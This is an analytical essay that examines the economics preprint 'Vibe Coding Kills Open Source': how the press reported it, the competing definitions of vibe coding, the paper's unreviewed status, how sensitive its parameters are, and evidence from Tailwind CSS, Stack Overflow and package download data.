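The longest treatment came five months later, in a feature on maintainers that the Financial Times magazine ran on 11 July 2026, though the paper takes up only a few paragraphs of it. For the feature, *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage*, Sam Learner, a journalist who programs the newspaper's graphics, interviewed Koren again and quoted the paper's conclusion, including its condition. The article that readers discussed on Tildes, *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, contains the same passage.

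By then Koren was talking less about revenue. There may not be much money in open source, he told Learner, "but every developer wants their package to be popular". A developer with that motive may have little reason to write something that only machines will use. Learner recognised the motive. Before he became a journalist he had released a free tool that traces the path of water down a river, and he could "draw a straight line" from its success to his job at the newspaper. His story shows how reputation can reward a developer, but it is an imperfect example for this paper, because people came to look at the rivers, and a coding agent that assembles packages for programmers would not have taken those visitors away.

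Learner qualified his description of how lost engagement outweighs faster programming with "in the researchers' model", but a few lines earlier he wrote that Koren "found" that developers' reasons for contributing weaken when bots replace human users. The economists assume this in the January paper. Learner may have been thinking of the newer, preliminary experiments with six coding models, which he went on to describe. In those experiments, downloads rose without a matching rise in engagement, which is closer to an observation of the mechanism than anything in the January paper. The result also lends some support to Hackaday's point, since it suggests that a model's recommendations affect which packages people install, though it doesn't show that training data explains the recommendations.

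In most of the feature, the maintainers Learner interviewed complain of a different problem, too much contact. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, had stopped paying outsiders for finding security flaws in it because of an "explosion of AI slop reports". Steve Ruiz had stopped accepting any outside contributions to his digital whiteboard, tldraw. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, described projects holding emergency meetings about how to handle the flow. He also recalled that, long before AI, people sent in the output of spellcheckers in the hope of calling themselves contributors.

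None of this contradicts the economists, because useless contact can rise while useful contact falls. But their model doesn't include engagement that takes up a maintainer's time without any benefit to them. Stenberg's troubles are evidence of this separate harm, which the paper mentions only in passing, though a reader of the feature could easily think they confirm the paper. Not every maintainer in the article depends on visitors for a living, either. The cloud company Vercel employs Rich Harris, who created the web framework Svelte, and supports his work on it.

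### The headlines

The table compares the headlines with what the articles made of the economists' condition.

| Outlet | Wording of the headline | The condition |
|---|---|---|
| PC Gamer | The paper's title in quotation marks, then "claims new paper" | Quoted from the abstract |
| Hackaday | "is killing" | Absent |
| Slashdot | The paper's title in quotation marks | Turned into a fact |
| Dataconomy (Gülen) | "threatens" | Kept, as "primarily" |
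| 404 Media | "Is Killing", then "Researchers Argue" | Absent from the opening |
| Tech Newsday | "could weaken" | Absent from the opening |
| heise (Masiero) | "endangers the material basis" | Quoted, as "primarily", but also turned into a fact |
| SlashGear | "Just As Problematic As Everyone Thought" | Turned into a fact |
| Financial Times (Learner) | A question about who will pick up the garbage | Quoted from the conclusion |

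The economists are partly to blame for the missing condition, because their own title leaves it out. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" contains no "if" or "could", and their remark that the paper is no "doom prophecy" comes in its closing paragraph. Dataconomy, heise and Tech Newsday used weaker verbs than the economists did, while Hackaday and 404 Media changed "kills" to "is killing". In the title of a theoretical paper, "kills" can be read as shorthand for open source dying in the model under the stated assumptions, but "is killing" can only describe something happening now.

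## What counts as vibe coding

The term "vibe coding" in the paper's title is as problematic as "kills". It was less than a year old when the economists posted their paper, and people were already using it for several different practices. Some cut maintainers off from users completely, while others hardly affect that contact.

### From Karpathy to PC Gamer

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in early February 2025. He described talking to a coding tool, accepting every change without reading it and pasting error messages back in until they went away. The idea was to "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy is an expert programmer who could have written the code himself, and he thought the method suited "throwaway weekend projects". According to *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues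 (2026), the post drew about 4.5 million views and Collins English Dictionary made the term its word of the year. A year later, Karpathy called the post a "throwaway tweet".

"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" describes vibe coding in its abstract as an AI agent building software by selecting and assembling open-source packages, "often" without the user reading documentation, reporting bugs or otherwise dealing with maintainers. This description applies whether or not anyone reads the resulting code.

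Few journalists repeated this definition. Gülen did, but Hackaday described vibe coding as asking a chatbot to write the code. 404 Media and PC Gamer used the term even more loosely.

| Who | What the person does | Does the code have to go unread? | Are packages part of the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | Talks to an AI tool and accepts whatever it writes | Yes | No |
| The economists | Lets an agent select and assemble packages | No | Yes |
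| Hackaday | Asks a chatbot to write the code | No, but the developer needn't understand it | No |
| 404 Media | Writes code quickly with an AI model's help | No, but people may not fully review it | No |
| PC Gamer | Uses AI tools to code a product | No | No |

PC Gamer describes vibe coding so broadly that the term includes a programmer who accepts one AI suggestion a day. Under that description, "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" becomes a claim about AI in programming generally.

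### Willison's objection

Within weeks of Karpathy's post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected to calling all AI-assisted programming "vibe coding" in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*. He argued that a programmer who has reviewed and tested the AI's code, and could explain it to somebody else, is simply developing software. Willison likes vibe coding and had published more than 80 experiments made that way, but he worried that the loose usage would give people a false idea of what careful programmers can do with AI.

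By his standard, the paper's title blames the wrong people. The economists' typical user is already a programmer, and they cite survey evidence that experienced developers keep control of design and implementation when they use agents. Most of those developers would not be vibe coding in Karpathy's sense. Since choosing packages is usually a design decision, some of them may not fit the economists' definition either.

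The usual reply is that the term's meaning has already changed. In May 2025, Willison complained in *Two publishers and three authors fail to understand what “vibe coding” means* about two forthcoming books, one of which promised "Production-Grade Software" in its subtitle. On the same day, Willison (2025) asked whether a broader definition would include a tool that completes a single line, or code copied from a forum that turned out to be AI-generated, and concluded that there was no clear line. By September, Hugging Face's *VibeGame* (2025) described a range of meanings from any use of AI when coding to not thinking about the code at all.

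Programmers who wanted to keep the narrow meaning also proposed separate names for careful work. In *Vibe engineering*, Willison (2025) half seriously suggested the title phrase. Karpathy later suggested "agentic engineering". Osmani preferred that term in *Agentic Engineering* because "vibe" makes a payment system sound casual. In February 2026, Willison added a note that Karpathy's phrase seemed to be winning.

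Two literature reviews from 2026 define vibe coding differently. Michels and colleagues adopt Willison's boundary. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, use a broader definition, which requires only that a developer states what she wants mainly in ordinary language and that an AI model writes and revises the code. They place unread code at the stricter end of a range. Their review analysed 266 sources, most of them blog posts, preprints and other work from outside peer-reviewed venues.

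Their counts support the claim that usage has widened. Of 157 sources that describe how people work, 69 include tests or similar checks on the AI's code. One study they quote found that some developers use the term for work that still involves editing and inspecting code by hand. However, nearly half of the 266 sources cover related topics rather than vibe coding itself, so the counts probably exaggerate somewhat how broadly the term is used.

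Academic definitions can be hard to classify. Meske (2025) defined vibe coding as people and generative AI creating software together through natural-language dialogue, without requiring that people leave the code unread. Michels and colleagues still list it as compatible with Willison's definition.

People use "vibe coding" broadly enough that the economists' choice of the term is defensible, but their definition is unusual. Siddeeq and colleagues sort the definitions they found into six groups, such as turning ordinary language into code or programming by people without training. None of the six concerns the choice of packages.

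Willison's boundary has since become harder to apply. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admitted that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for software that other people will depend on. He compared this to using an image-resizing service built by another team at his company. He would read the documentation, start using the service, and look at its code only if something broke.

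Programmers have long used open-source packages in much the same way, without reading the source code. The maintainer of the bakery's calendar needed users to read the documentation and report the error when 29 February was missing, but never expected them to read the code. Willison's test, whether a programmer has read the AI's code, doesn't show whether she has read a package's documentation or reported its bugs.

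### Four ways to build the bakery's app

Four people might build the bakery's ordering app with an agent, and the definitions differ on which of them would be vibe coding. No definition reliably identifies the people the maintainer no longer hears from.

| Case | Karpathy's definition | The economists' definition | Hackaday's definition | Does the calendar's maintainer lose engagement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
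| An engineer reviews every line | No | Yes, if the agent chose the package | Yes | Sometimes |
| A developer names the package and the agent installs it | Only if she leaves the code unread | No in the abstract, yes in the equations | Yes | Yes, but the package keeps its name recognition |
| A non-programmer never sees a package name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if she would otherwise have used it directly or hired someone who did |
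| The agent writes the calendar itself | Only if nobody reads the code | No | Yes | Yes, and the download as well |

An engineer who reviews every line of the agent's code is more likely to visit the project's documentation, but she won't necessarily do so. When she reaches the line that loads the calendar package by name, she may open the documentation to check that the agent has used the package properly, and could discover the paid version with online booking there. She may also just ask the agent to explain the line.

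The developer who names the package doesn't fit the paper's abstract, because she made the selection herself, but she does fit its model, in which users pick their own packages. The maintainer loses her visits to the documentation and probably any sale. But she knows the package's name and may recommend it to a colleague, which would give the maintainer some of the reputation that the model's main case assumes is lost.

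The bakery's owner, who has never programmed, might instead ask an agent for the app. She would fit every definition of vibe coding, and the maintainer would never hear from her. But the maintainer would lose nothing if she would otherwise have taken orders by telephone. If a package has 100 direct users and 100 newcomers start using it through agents, mediated use becomes 50% of the total, even though all the original users still use it directly. In the economists' model, which has no newcomers, the same share means that half of the direct users have gone.

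There may be many people like the owner. Willison hoped that vibe coding would let millions of new people build their own tools. The model leaves these people out, even though they best match the popular image of a vibe coder.

In the fourth case, the agent writes the calendar from scratch. The maintainer loses the visits, the bug report and even the download, so this is worse for them than mediated use. But it doesn't count as vibe coding under the economists' definition, because the agent hasn't selected any package. It also doesn't raise the mediated share, which covers only people who use some package. If users who once had an agent install the calendar now have it write one, the share goes down even though the maintainer is no better off.

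Agents can already replace packages much larger than a calendar. In December 2025, Willison collected several examples of HTML5 parsers, which turn the text of a web page into a structure other software can use. After Emil Stenström released one in Python, other programmers had coding agents produce versions in JavaScript, OCaml and Swift. The Swift version depends on no other package. Its creator, Kyle Howells, compared the speed of several parsers. The Python, JavaScript and Swift versions took between 1,035 and 4,189 milliseconds, while html5ever, which is written in Rust, took 303. Part of that gap is due to differences in speed between the languages rather than to the agents' code.

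These were deliberate experiments by skilled programmers, who checked the results against an existing set of tests. Anil Madhavapeddy, who made the OCaml version, was unsure whether to publish it in the language's main package repository. Excellent parsers already existed there, and he feared that releasing his might drive away their human maintainers.

A user may not know which case applies. Willison once asked Claude to make SLOCCount, a 2001 tool that counts lines of code, run in a web page. He had named the software he wanted, as in the second case. The result seemed to work, so he put it online without reviewing it. He later found that Claude had abandoned the original code and rewritten the tool in JavaScript, which put him in the fourth case.

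### Mediated use without the label

The economists have a good answer to most complaints about their wording. Their model depends on mediated use, whatever people call it, so replacing "vibe coding" with "mediated use" throughout the paper would leave every result unchanged. The calendar's maintainer loses as much from an engineer who reviews each line but never opens the documentation as from a hobbyist who accepts everything.

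This answers Willison's objection for the model but not for the title. It also weakens the paper's evidence on adoption, because a figure for AI coding no longer necessarily measures v, the mediated share of use.

The economists rely on two figures for the share of code written by AI: an estimate of about 29% for new Python functions at the end of 2024, and Dario Amodei's "70, 80, 90 percent" for Anthropic. v could be lower or higher than that share.

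It could be lower because many functions use no outside package, and because some people who let an agent write the code still read the documentation. It could be higher because people also skip the documentation when they write code themselves. One Hackaday reader said he used AI to filter answers on programming forums and adapted any code it gave him. He would add little to a count of AI-written functions, but he may have stopped visiting a project's website.

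The choice of figure makes a large difference to the paper's result. If maintainers earned only from direct engagement and θ were 3, users would be about 12% worse off under its formulas with v at 0.29, and about 58% worse off with v at 0.9. The economists write that vibe coding went from near zero to "majority usage" within two years, but only one of their two figures, Amodei's, is above half, and it covers a single company.

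The estimate of θ, which measures how readily users switch between direct use and an agent, also depends on adoption. The economists infer a value of about 2.8 from observed adoption and from experiments in which AI raised programmers' productivity by 26–56%. In their formula, that value corresponds to adoption of roughly 48–71%. With adoption of 29%, even the 26% productivity gain gives a θ of about 1.5, which is the value they use for σ. The predicted loss to users disappears when θ is no larger than σ. This check is crude because it combines numbers from different groups of programmers, but it suggests that the economists need a measurement of v for more than the headline scenario.

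The economists also use v to determine both how much productivity users gain from agents and, in the main case, how much contact maintainers lose. The word "often" in their abstract allows the two to differ. Suppose agents handle 70% of use, but half of the people using them still engage with projects as much as direct users do. The reward per user then falls by 35% instead of 70%, as it does when half of maintainers' revenue is protected, and users again end up better off. They can represent this case by setting the "vibe discount" to one half.

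A better measure of v would compare a package's use with the visits and questions it receives. Tailwind allows a rough estimate, since its use grew while visits to its documentation fell by the 40% that PC Gamer reported. If direct users still looked things up as often as before, at most 60% of Tailwind's use would now be direct, and v for Tailwind would be at least 0.4. The true figure could be lower, because developers who have used Tailwind for years may also need the documentation less.

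## What it means that the paper was not peer reviewed

"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" appeared as a preprint before any journal referee had questioned the economists about their model, including how they would measure v. This is normal for new work in economics. How much the lack of review should worry a reader depends on what referees would have looked at.

### What arXiv, CEPR and journals check

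ArXiv's moderators, mostly volunteer researchers, check that a submission is research and fits a subject the site covers. They don't check whether it is correct, and most papers go online within days. CEPR issues discussion papers by economists in its own network, so it screens authors more than individual papers. The series circulates unfinished work for comment. The CEPR number the paper received in February therefore didn't mean anyone had refereed it.

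At a journal, an editor first decides whether a paper deserves review. If it does, a few economists read it, usually anonymously, and advise the editor whether to publish it. Referees of a theoretical paper follow the proofs, though not always line by line. They question the assumptions, ask what happens with different numbers, and often ask for a substantial rewrite.

Peer review is slow. In 2002 the economist Glenn Ellison reported that leading journals took about two years to accept a paper, up from six to nine months three decades earlier, partly because they had begun to demand more revision. Koren and his co-authors circulated an early version of his most cited article, on imported parts and materials, through CEPR in 2005, but it did not come out in a journal until 2015.

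Economists post working papers before peer review so that colleagues can comment on and use the results, and so that nobody else gets credit for the idea. Speed also mattered here because a paper that entered a two-year review in January 2026 would come out in 2028, when the coding agents it describes would be long out of date.

### How outlets described the paper's status

The trade article that Kapernikov reposted was the plainest, saying that the paper was a preprint and "has not yet undergone peer review". Hackaday called it a "pre-print paper" without explaining the term, and in the same sentence described its authors as "high-profile researchers". PC Gamer called it "newly-published" and said its authors were experts from several institutions. Slashdot printed "arxiv.org" beside the headline, which is enough for readers who know what arXiv is.

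Others used words that could describe a paper whether or not it had been peer reviewed. 404 Media called it "a new study", Masiero called it a study, and Gülen called it "a new economics paper". SlashGear referred to its "publication", and Learner wrote that the researchers had "released" it.

None of these descriptions is false, since posting a paper on arXiv does publish it. "Study" may have misled readers more than "published" did, because it suggests that somebody measured something. 404 Media's readers would have learned more from being told that the paper presents a model than from being told that it was a preprint.

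Critics paid little attention to the lack of peer review. Whitacre wrote that the economists had "published" the paper and disputed their idea of what open source is. In *Will "Vibe Coding" Kill Open Source?*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, the blogger calls it "an arXiv paper" and attacks its "shaky premise" that many projects rely on contact with users to survive. Slashdot's readers mostly objected that few projects earn money this way. A journal's referees might not have raised that objection. Programmers see at once that combining every motive into one reward per user leaves out people they know, but economists who work with models of this kind may find it natural.

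Calling the paper "unreviewed" can cast doubt on its mathematics, the numbers the economists put into it, or whether its assumptions describe open source. The mathematics is much stronger than the numbers or the assumptions.

### Whether the mathematics follows

The main theorems follow from the paper's equations, and checking them takes little more than algebra with exponents. The mistakes are in the commentary, where the economists give two different directions for the quality threshold and reverse one effect of release costs. They also use the symbol ω for two unrelated quantities.

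A looser piece of reasoning concerns their claim that even without AI, developers start fewer projects than would be best for society. The economists say this holds whenever a developer's reward per user, π, is smaller than average quality multiplied by the productivity factor u. Their proof is mostly a verbal argument. Working through their equations gives a slightly different condition:

$$\frac{\text{benefit per user}}{\pi} > \sigma\left(1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) \approx 1.33$$

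This condition is easy to satisfy. The economists estimate that users receive about a thousand times what developers spend on building software. In their model, that spending is half of π, so users receive about 500 times π. Their conclusion holds by a wide margin, though for a reason they don't quite give.

A good referee would probably have caught all of this, and the corrections would have left the main results where they are.

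### Where the numbers come from

Borrowing values from research on other things, as the economists mostly did, is common practice when nobody has measured the quantity a model needs.

**Switching between packages (σ = 1.5).** The economists write that no direct estimates exist for open source. They instead use a 2005 article by Matthew Clements and Hiroshi Ohashi, which estimates how much a wider choice of games increased demand for consoles in the American video game market from 1994 to 2002. The markets are similar in that a console with few games is worth little, as is a programming language with few packages. But a console owner buys many games and wants them to differ, whereas the bakery needs only one calendar.

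The economists call 1.5 an upper bound for σ because they think packages replace one another less easily than games do. That isn't obvious, since two calendar packages may do almost the same job, unlike a racing game and a football game. Coding agents may also make it easier to switch packages, because they can rewrite the code that connects a package to the app. If σ is higher than 1.5, losing packages harms users less.

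The value for differences in quality, γ = 3, is the only one of the four that comes from open-source data. GitHub users can star a project, partly to bookmark it and partly to show approval. A few projects have huge numbers of stars and most have hardly any. The economists fitted a Pareto distribution to these counts and found that γ divided by σ is about 2. They multiplied this by their σ of 1.5, which comes from video games, to get 3, so any error in σ carries over into γ.

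Stars are also a poor guide to use. *ADK Arena* (2026) compares toolkits for building AI agents. One of them, MetaGPT, had the second-most stars (67,500) but only about 42,000 downloads a month, while Anthropic's toolkit had 3,300 stars and 103.8 million downloads. The five most downloaded toolkits accounted for more than 93% of all downloads. If the ratio were 2, the top five of 13 toolkits would account for about 62%, and the top five of a longer list would account for less. Automated systems inflate download counts, and such a young field may be unusual. Still, the figures suggest that use is much more concentrated than stars are, which would put γ closer to σ.

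The economists infer a value of 3 or 4 for θ, which represents switching between direct use and an agent, partly from experiments in which AI raised productivity by an estimated 26–56%.

Those two percentages measure different things. The 26% is the increase in completed tasks in field experiments at companies. The 56% is the reduction in time in a 2023 experiment, where programmers took about 71 minutes to write a small web server with an AI assistant and about 161 minutes without one. Cutting the time by 56% raises output per hour by about 126%.

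The difference is large enough to change the paper's conclusion. With v at 0.7, a 26% gain implies a θ of about 5.2. A 126% gain implies a θ of about 1.5, the same as σ, and the predicted loss to users disappears. The 126% figure comes from a single short task, which is weak evidence, but the economists' range excludes it.

Newer evidence doesn't narrow the range much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Autocomplete tools, which suggest the next lines as a programmer types, raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. Taken at face value, the last figure implies a θ of about 1.2, and users would be better off. But the gains in finished software were much smaller than the gains in commits, and a smaller gain means a higher θ.

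Malo and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a randomised trial, in which the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. The economists' model cannot account for that result, because in it an extra option can never make a user less productive.

A more basic problem is that all these experiments compare programming with AI to programming without it. θ describes how readily a person switches between two ways of using the same package, a narrower choice that nobody in these experiments faced.

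The economists base the weight of existing software (β = 1/3) on studies of how much firms' output depends on labour and on software or other intangible assets. In these studies, a 1% increase in labour goes with 0.6–0.7% more output, and a 1% increase in software or intangibles goes with 0.03–0.36% more. The economists describe the second effect as roughly half the first, which is true only near the top of the software range. They also consider a value of two-thirds, reasoning that about two-thirds of developers' effort goes into the kind of work where packages help most.

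The same studies find that software and labour are substitutes, so firms shift towards software when it gets cheaper. The economists report this finding but use a Cobb–Douglas formula, which keeps software's share of a project's cost at a third however cheap or productive software becomes. If that share grows as agents improve, AI helps developers more than it does in their model.

### How much the doubtful numbers matter

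The table shows how two of the paper's best-known results change when one value changes. One column gives the loss to users in the main case, where v is 0.7. The other recalculates the paper's 84% figure for keeping entry at its old level. All figures are calculated from the paper's formulas. Changing σ also changes γ, because the GitHub data fix only the ratio between them.

| Value changed | Loss to users | Threatened reward that has to survive |
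|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 84% |
| σ = 1 | 62% | 85% |
| σ = 2 | 20% | 83% |
| γ = 1.65 | 40% | 82% |
| γ = 6 | 35% | 85% |
| θ = 2 | 20% | 76% |
| θ = 5 | 47% | 90% |
| β = 0.1 | 34% | 95% |
| β = 2/3 | 40% | 72% |

GitHub stars are a weak measure, but this hardly matters, because even large changes in γ have little effect on the loss to users or the 84%. The video game figure strongly affects the loss to users but barely affects the 84%. The reverse is true of β, and θ affects both.

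The 84% that Slashdot reported is therefore less certain than it looks, and anything from about 72% to 95% would be defensible. The loss to users is even less certain. It ranges from 20% to 62% in the table, and becomes a gain if θ is lower than σ. The economists rule out a gain with a sensible assumption, but the numbers they cite don't show that the assumption holds.

Variety falls by 70% in every row, the most stable prediction in the paper but also the one based least on evidence. The cost of labour and the cost of releasing a package do not affect these comparisons as long as AI leaves them unchanged.

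### What the economists say is missing

The economists write in their limitations section that measuring θ and β "remains essential", and that the rapid spread of AI tools suggests a high θ without proving it. They would like to estimate θ from people's actual choices.

They list several simplifications as well:

- The model has no teams. The economists write that larger teams soften the damage, but only marginally, and give no figure.
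- An agent may miss parts of a large package that a person would find, which the model ignores.
- There is no separate sector of companies that sell finished software to many clients. Such companies can charge for access directly, so agents threaten them in a different way.
- Apart from the software-begets-software effect, a project gains nothing from being popular. The economists think that adding such network effects could make the decline faster.

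The fixed number of users is not on the list, although it may matter more than anything that is.

Referees might have asked the economists for a version of the model in which AI attracts new users. They could not have determined how many maintainers depend on direct engagement, because that requires data about maintainers. Referees at a leading journal did review Melitz's trade model, but they assessed it as an account of exporters, not of open-source software.

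### Later versions and citations

The reposted trade article identifies the text it describes as version 1. The abstract, which mentions no experiments, was unchanged when CEPR issued the paper in February. By April, Koren was describing the tests on six coding models as a new part of the paper, so they probably belong to a revision from that spring or later, though it is unclear which version first contained them.

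In the Financial Times feature, Learner describes the experiments and then quotes a sentence from the paper's conclusion that was already in the January version. A reader who checks that version for the experiments will find the quotation but not the results.

The paper seems to have remained a working paper through 2026. Malo and colleagues cited it as an arXiv preprint in October, which fits its EconPapers listing in November. Ten months without journal publication does not suggest a problem in economics, where a paper may well still be waiting for its first referee reports.

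EconPapers showed no citations of the CEPR version at the end of May, though such counts often lag. The researchers who have cited the paper since then have used it as background and haven't tested it. Malo and colleagues write only that AI-mediated use "can" reduce the returns that support maintainers. Michels and colleagues use the model as a theoretical frame in their August review of vibe coding research. They report the loss of welfare but omit the condition the paper attaches to it, as some news outlets had done six months earlier.

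## Whether projects depend on human attention

The economic theory in "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" holds only if AI agents take people away from the places where maintainers meet their users, and if maintainers need that contact enough to give up without it. The evidence that people leave is fairly strong, at least for one company's documentation and one large website. There is much less evidence that maintainers then give up.

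### Tailwind CSS

Programmers use Tailwind CSS to style web pages by adding short labels to the code, such as one that centres a button. There are so many labels that people used to look them up in the documentation, where Tailwind Labs also advertised the page designs it sold. A coding agent can write the labels without looking them up.

The company behind Tailwind CSS laid off three of its four engineers on 6 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue*. Adam Wathan announced the layoffs on GitHub the next day while turning down an outsider's proposal to publish the documentation in a format designed for AI models. The format would have made Tailwind easier for agents to use and given people another reason not to visit the documentation site. Wathan wrote that Tailwind was growing faster than ever but revenue was down close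 to 80%. He saw "no correlation between making Tailwind easier to use" and being able to pay for its development.

The widely reported layoff figure of 75% applies only to Tailwind's engineers. According to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning*, three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee remained, so the company had shrunk from eight people to five. TBPN Digest's *Tailwind CSS lays off team* (2026) puts the Tailwind framework's downloads at 75 million a month.

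Tailwind's two best-known figures don't fit together as neatly as the coverage suggests. Visits to its documentation fell by about 40%, but revenue fell by almost 80%, so each remaining visit brings in about a third of what it used to.

The people who stopped visiting may have been the most likely to buy. The traffic and revenue figures may also cover different periods, since Wathan measured traffic from early 2023 but gave no starting date for revenue. TBPN Digest suggests another explanation. AI agents now generate the kind of page components that Tailwind Labs was selling, which would have reduced sales even if everyone had kept reading the documentation. The economists' model includes only the loss of visitors, so Tailwind's 80% drop in revenue probably overstates the effect of that loss alone.

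A similar problem affects Josh Comeau, who teaches web development online. He told Learner that his latest course drew a third as many enrolments as earlier launches. Students may have stopped looking for courses or may no longer want to learn what he teaches.

It is unclear whether new money has replaced Tailwind's lost sales. Wathan had forecast that the company would be unable to meet its payroll within six months, according to NativeFirst's *Open Source Is Dying and Vibe Coding Is Holding the Pillow*, and TBPN Digest reported that he was open to selling the company. In late February, Whitacre still described the company's support for the framework as under threat.

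### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions, provides the best evidence that AI reduces public contact, because researchers had something to compare it with.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared activity on the site before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where it was less help at the time. If all these sites had declined together, the cause would probably have been something other than ChatGPT.

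To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose weekly posts fall from 100 to 72 on Stack Overflow and from 100 to 96 on the comparison sites. Without ChatGPT, Stack Overflow's posts would presumably have fallen to 96 too. Since 72 is 25% below 96, ChatGPT's estimated effect is a 25% fall, which is roughly what the researchers found within six months of its release.

Two further results make the explanation more convincing. INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* reports that questions about Python and JavaScript, two of the most widely used programming languages, fell by more than the site's average. The quality of posts, judged by users' votes, did not change significantly, though it should have risen if ChatGPT had mainly replaced careless questions.

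Programmers asked more than 100,000 questions a month on the site just before ChatGPT's release and fewer than 1,500 in June 2026, according to Learner. The share of questions that get a response has halved from about 80%. Nobody has separated AI's effect on this later decline from that of other causes. The original method would no longer work well, because people in Russia and China now have capable chatbots and AI has become very good at mathematics.

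Some readers of the coverage blamed Stack Overflow itself. They remembered experienced users closing beginners' questions or mocking them, and the number of questions was already falling before 2022. But the hostility was years old by then, so it doesn't explain the sudden extra drop just after ChatGPT appeared. It may explain why people left so readily once they could ask elsewhere. A project whose maintainer answers politely might therefore lose fewer users.

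A more basic limit of the study, for open source, is that most people who answer on Stack Overflow are other users, so a question there about the bakery's calendar might never have reached its maintainer. If the user would otherwise have asked the maintainer directly, the question's disappearance could even have saved the maintainer some work. Koren and colleagues also chart a fall in Stack Overflow questions about Tailwind as a sign that people engage with it less. But questions about nearly everything have disappeared from the site, so the chart is weak evidence about Tailwind in particular.

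People still ask questions. Johannes Wachs, who co-wrote the preprint, told Learner that the data from these conversations still exists, "but that's private now". When the bakery's developer complains to her agent that the calendar skips 29 February, the AI company may learn from the conversation, but the calendar's maintainer can't see it.

### Downloads without people

The most direct way to test the theory would be to track many packages and check whether engagement keeps up with use. Koren's team tried this in experiments with six coding models, in which downloads rose without a matching rise in engagement. Learner, who reported the result, gives no figures, doesn't name the models and doesn't explain how the team measured engagement. Engagement could mean documentation visits, bug reports or stars, which matter to maintainers in very different ways.

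Even a large gap between a package's downloads and its engagement wouldn't prove that maintainers had lost anything, because agents may be bringing in newcomers who would never have used the package directly. The drop in visits to Tailwind's documentation is better evidence for the preprint's model because it shows an actual decline in engagement.

*Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) examines an earlier kind of AI tool, GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot fully supported the language Python but not R. Batikas compared the Python and R versions of 1,351 packages over 36 months, before and after October 2021, when access to Copilot rose from under 5,000 people to about 100,000 in a month.

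Downloads of the Python versions rose by 10.3% relative to the R versions. Forks, which are copies of a project that programmers often make to change it, rose by 2.6%. There were therefore about 7% fewer forks per download, which is the gap the economists describe, but more forks in total. Copilot at that time only completed code for people who still chose and connected packages themselves, so its successors may well have a larger effect.

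Batikas also tested whether AI influences which packages people use. When he had models complete the line of code that loads a package, they favoured the quarter of packages that other software already relied on most, by a factor of 2.33. Only those packages gained new projects that build on them, and the gain appeared in Python but not in R. This supports the part of the six-model result that says recommendations lead to use.

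Download counts have become a poor guide to how many people care about a package. Downloads of ten Python data libraries have all grown faster since around May 2024, when AI models became more useful for programming, according to Probabl's *Data deep dive #1*. Some of that growth probably comes from new human users and some from software reinstalling the same package automatically. In an extreme case listed in *OSS Is Going Just Great*, a timeline of open source's troubles, 128 phantom packages, registered under names that AI models had made up, collected 121,539 downloads in about seven months.

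There is also evidence of rising human participation. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) covers all 33,228 pull requests (proposed code changes) accepted by vLLM and SGLang, two popular projects for running AI models. The number of contributors and the number of comments per request both rose substantially, and people rather than bots accounted for 80–85% of the increase in comments.

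This shows that a project can attract more people while AI tools spread. It is weaker evidence about the calendar, because these two projects are at the centre of the AI boom and many companies depend on them. The data also leaves out rejected pull requests, where most worthless contributions would be, and comments pasted from a chatbot presumably count as human.

### Maintainers who can do without visitors

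The most common objection to the paper is that few projects sell anything through their documentation. The economists also count reputation and job offers as rewards. This makes their assumption relevant to many more maintainers, but it also makes the strongest form, in which every reward falls in exact proportion to direct use, less likely to hold. If an agent rather than a person installs the calendar, the maintainer completely loses a sale of the paid version. The maintainer can still take pride in a rising download count, and their employer may not notice any difference.

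A related objection is that many maintainers are salaried, and employees' labour makes up most of the estimated $7.7 billion that organisations put into open source each year. But those salaries still depend on the employer's income. Tailwind's engineers lost theirs when the company ran short of customers. Rich Harris's position at Vercel looks safer, because Vercel sells hosting, which a website needs whether a person or an agent built it.

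There is no good measure of how much of maintainers' reward does not depend on visits. In the economists' model, that share largely determines whether users end up better or worse off.

Whitacre objects to treating these rewards as the purpose of open source, which he calls a "gift community", separate from any associated company. Wathan would probably disagree, at least about his own project, since he wrote that without customers his company couldn't afford to maintain the framework. The licence allows a community to take over Tailwind CSS if Tailwind Labs closed, but somebody would still have to do the work its engineers did.

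Whitacre's main example of open source thriving is OpenClaw, an AI agent that Peter Steinberger built largely by vibe coding. In three months it became the 14th most popular project on GitHub, with more stars than the official copy of Linux there. Its users were holding meetups in many cities, and Steinberger was handing it to a foundation rather than building a company on it.

But people choose OpenClaw by name and talk about it, unlike a calendar that an agent picks on someone's behalf. Its success also fits the economists' model, in which a few excellent projects keep doing well while most others disappear. The Wall Street Journal's *Vibe-Coded AI 'Slop' Is Flooding the World With Potentially Dangerous Code* (2026) reports that two engineers who built OpenClaw's core have since warned about "vibe slop", software that people generate without designing or testing it properly.

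Even a maintainer who wants neither money nor praise eventually needs other people. Daniel Stenberg has funding to work full time on curl, but he told Learner that the project's other contributors were volunteers who "tend to come and go", and that he couldn't depend on who would be there tomorrow. New maintainers usually start as users who report a fault, then fix one, and after some years know the project well enough to run it. When a coding agent works around a fault inside a user's app, the user no longer takes the first step of reporting it.

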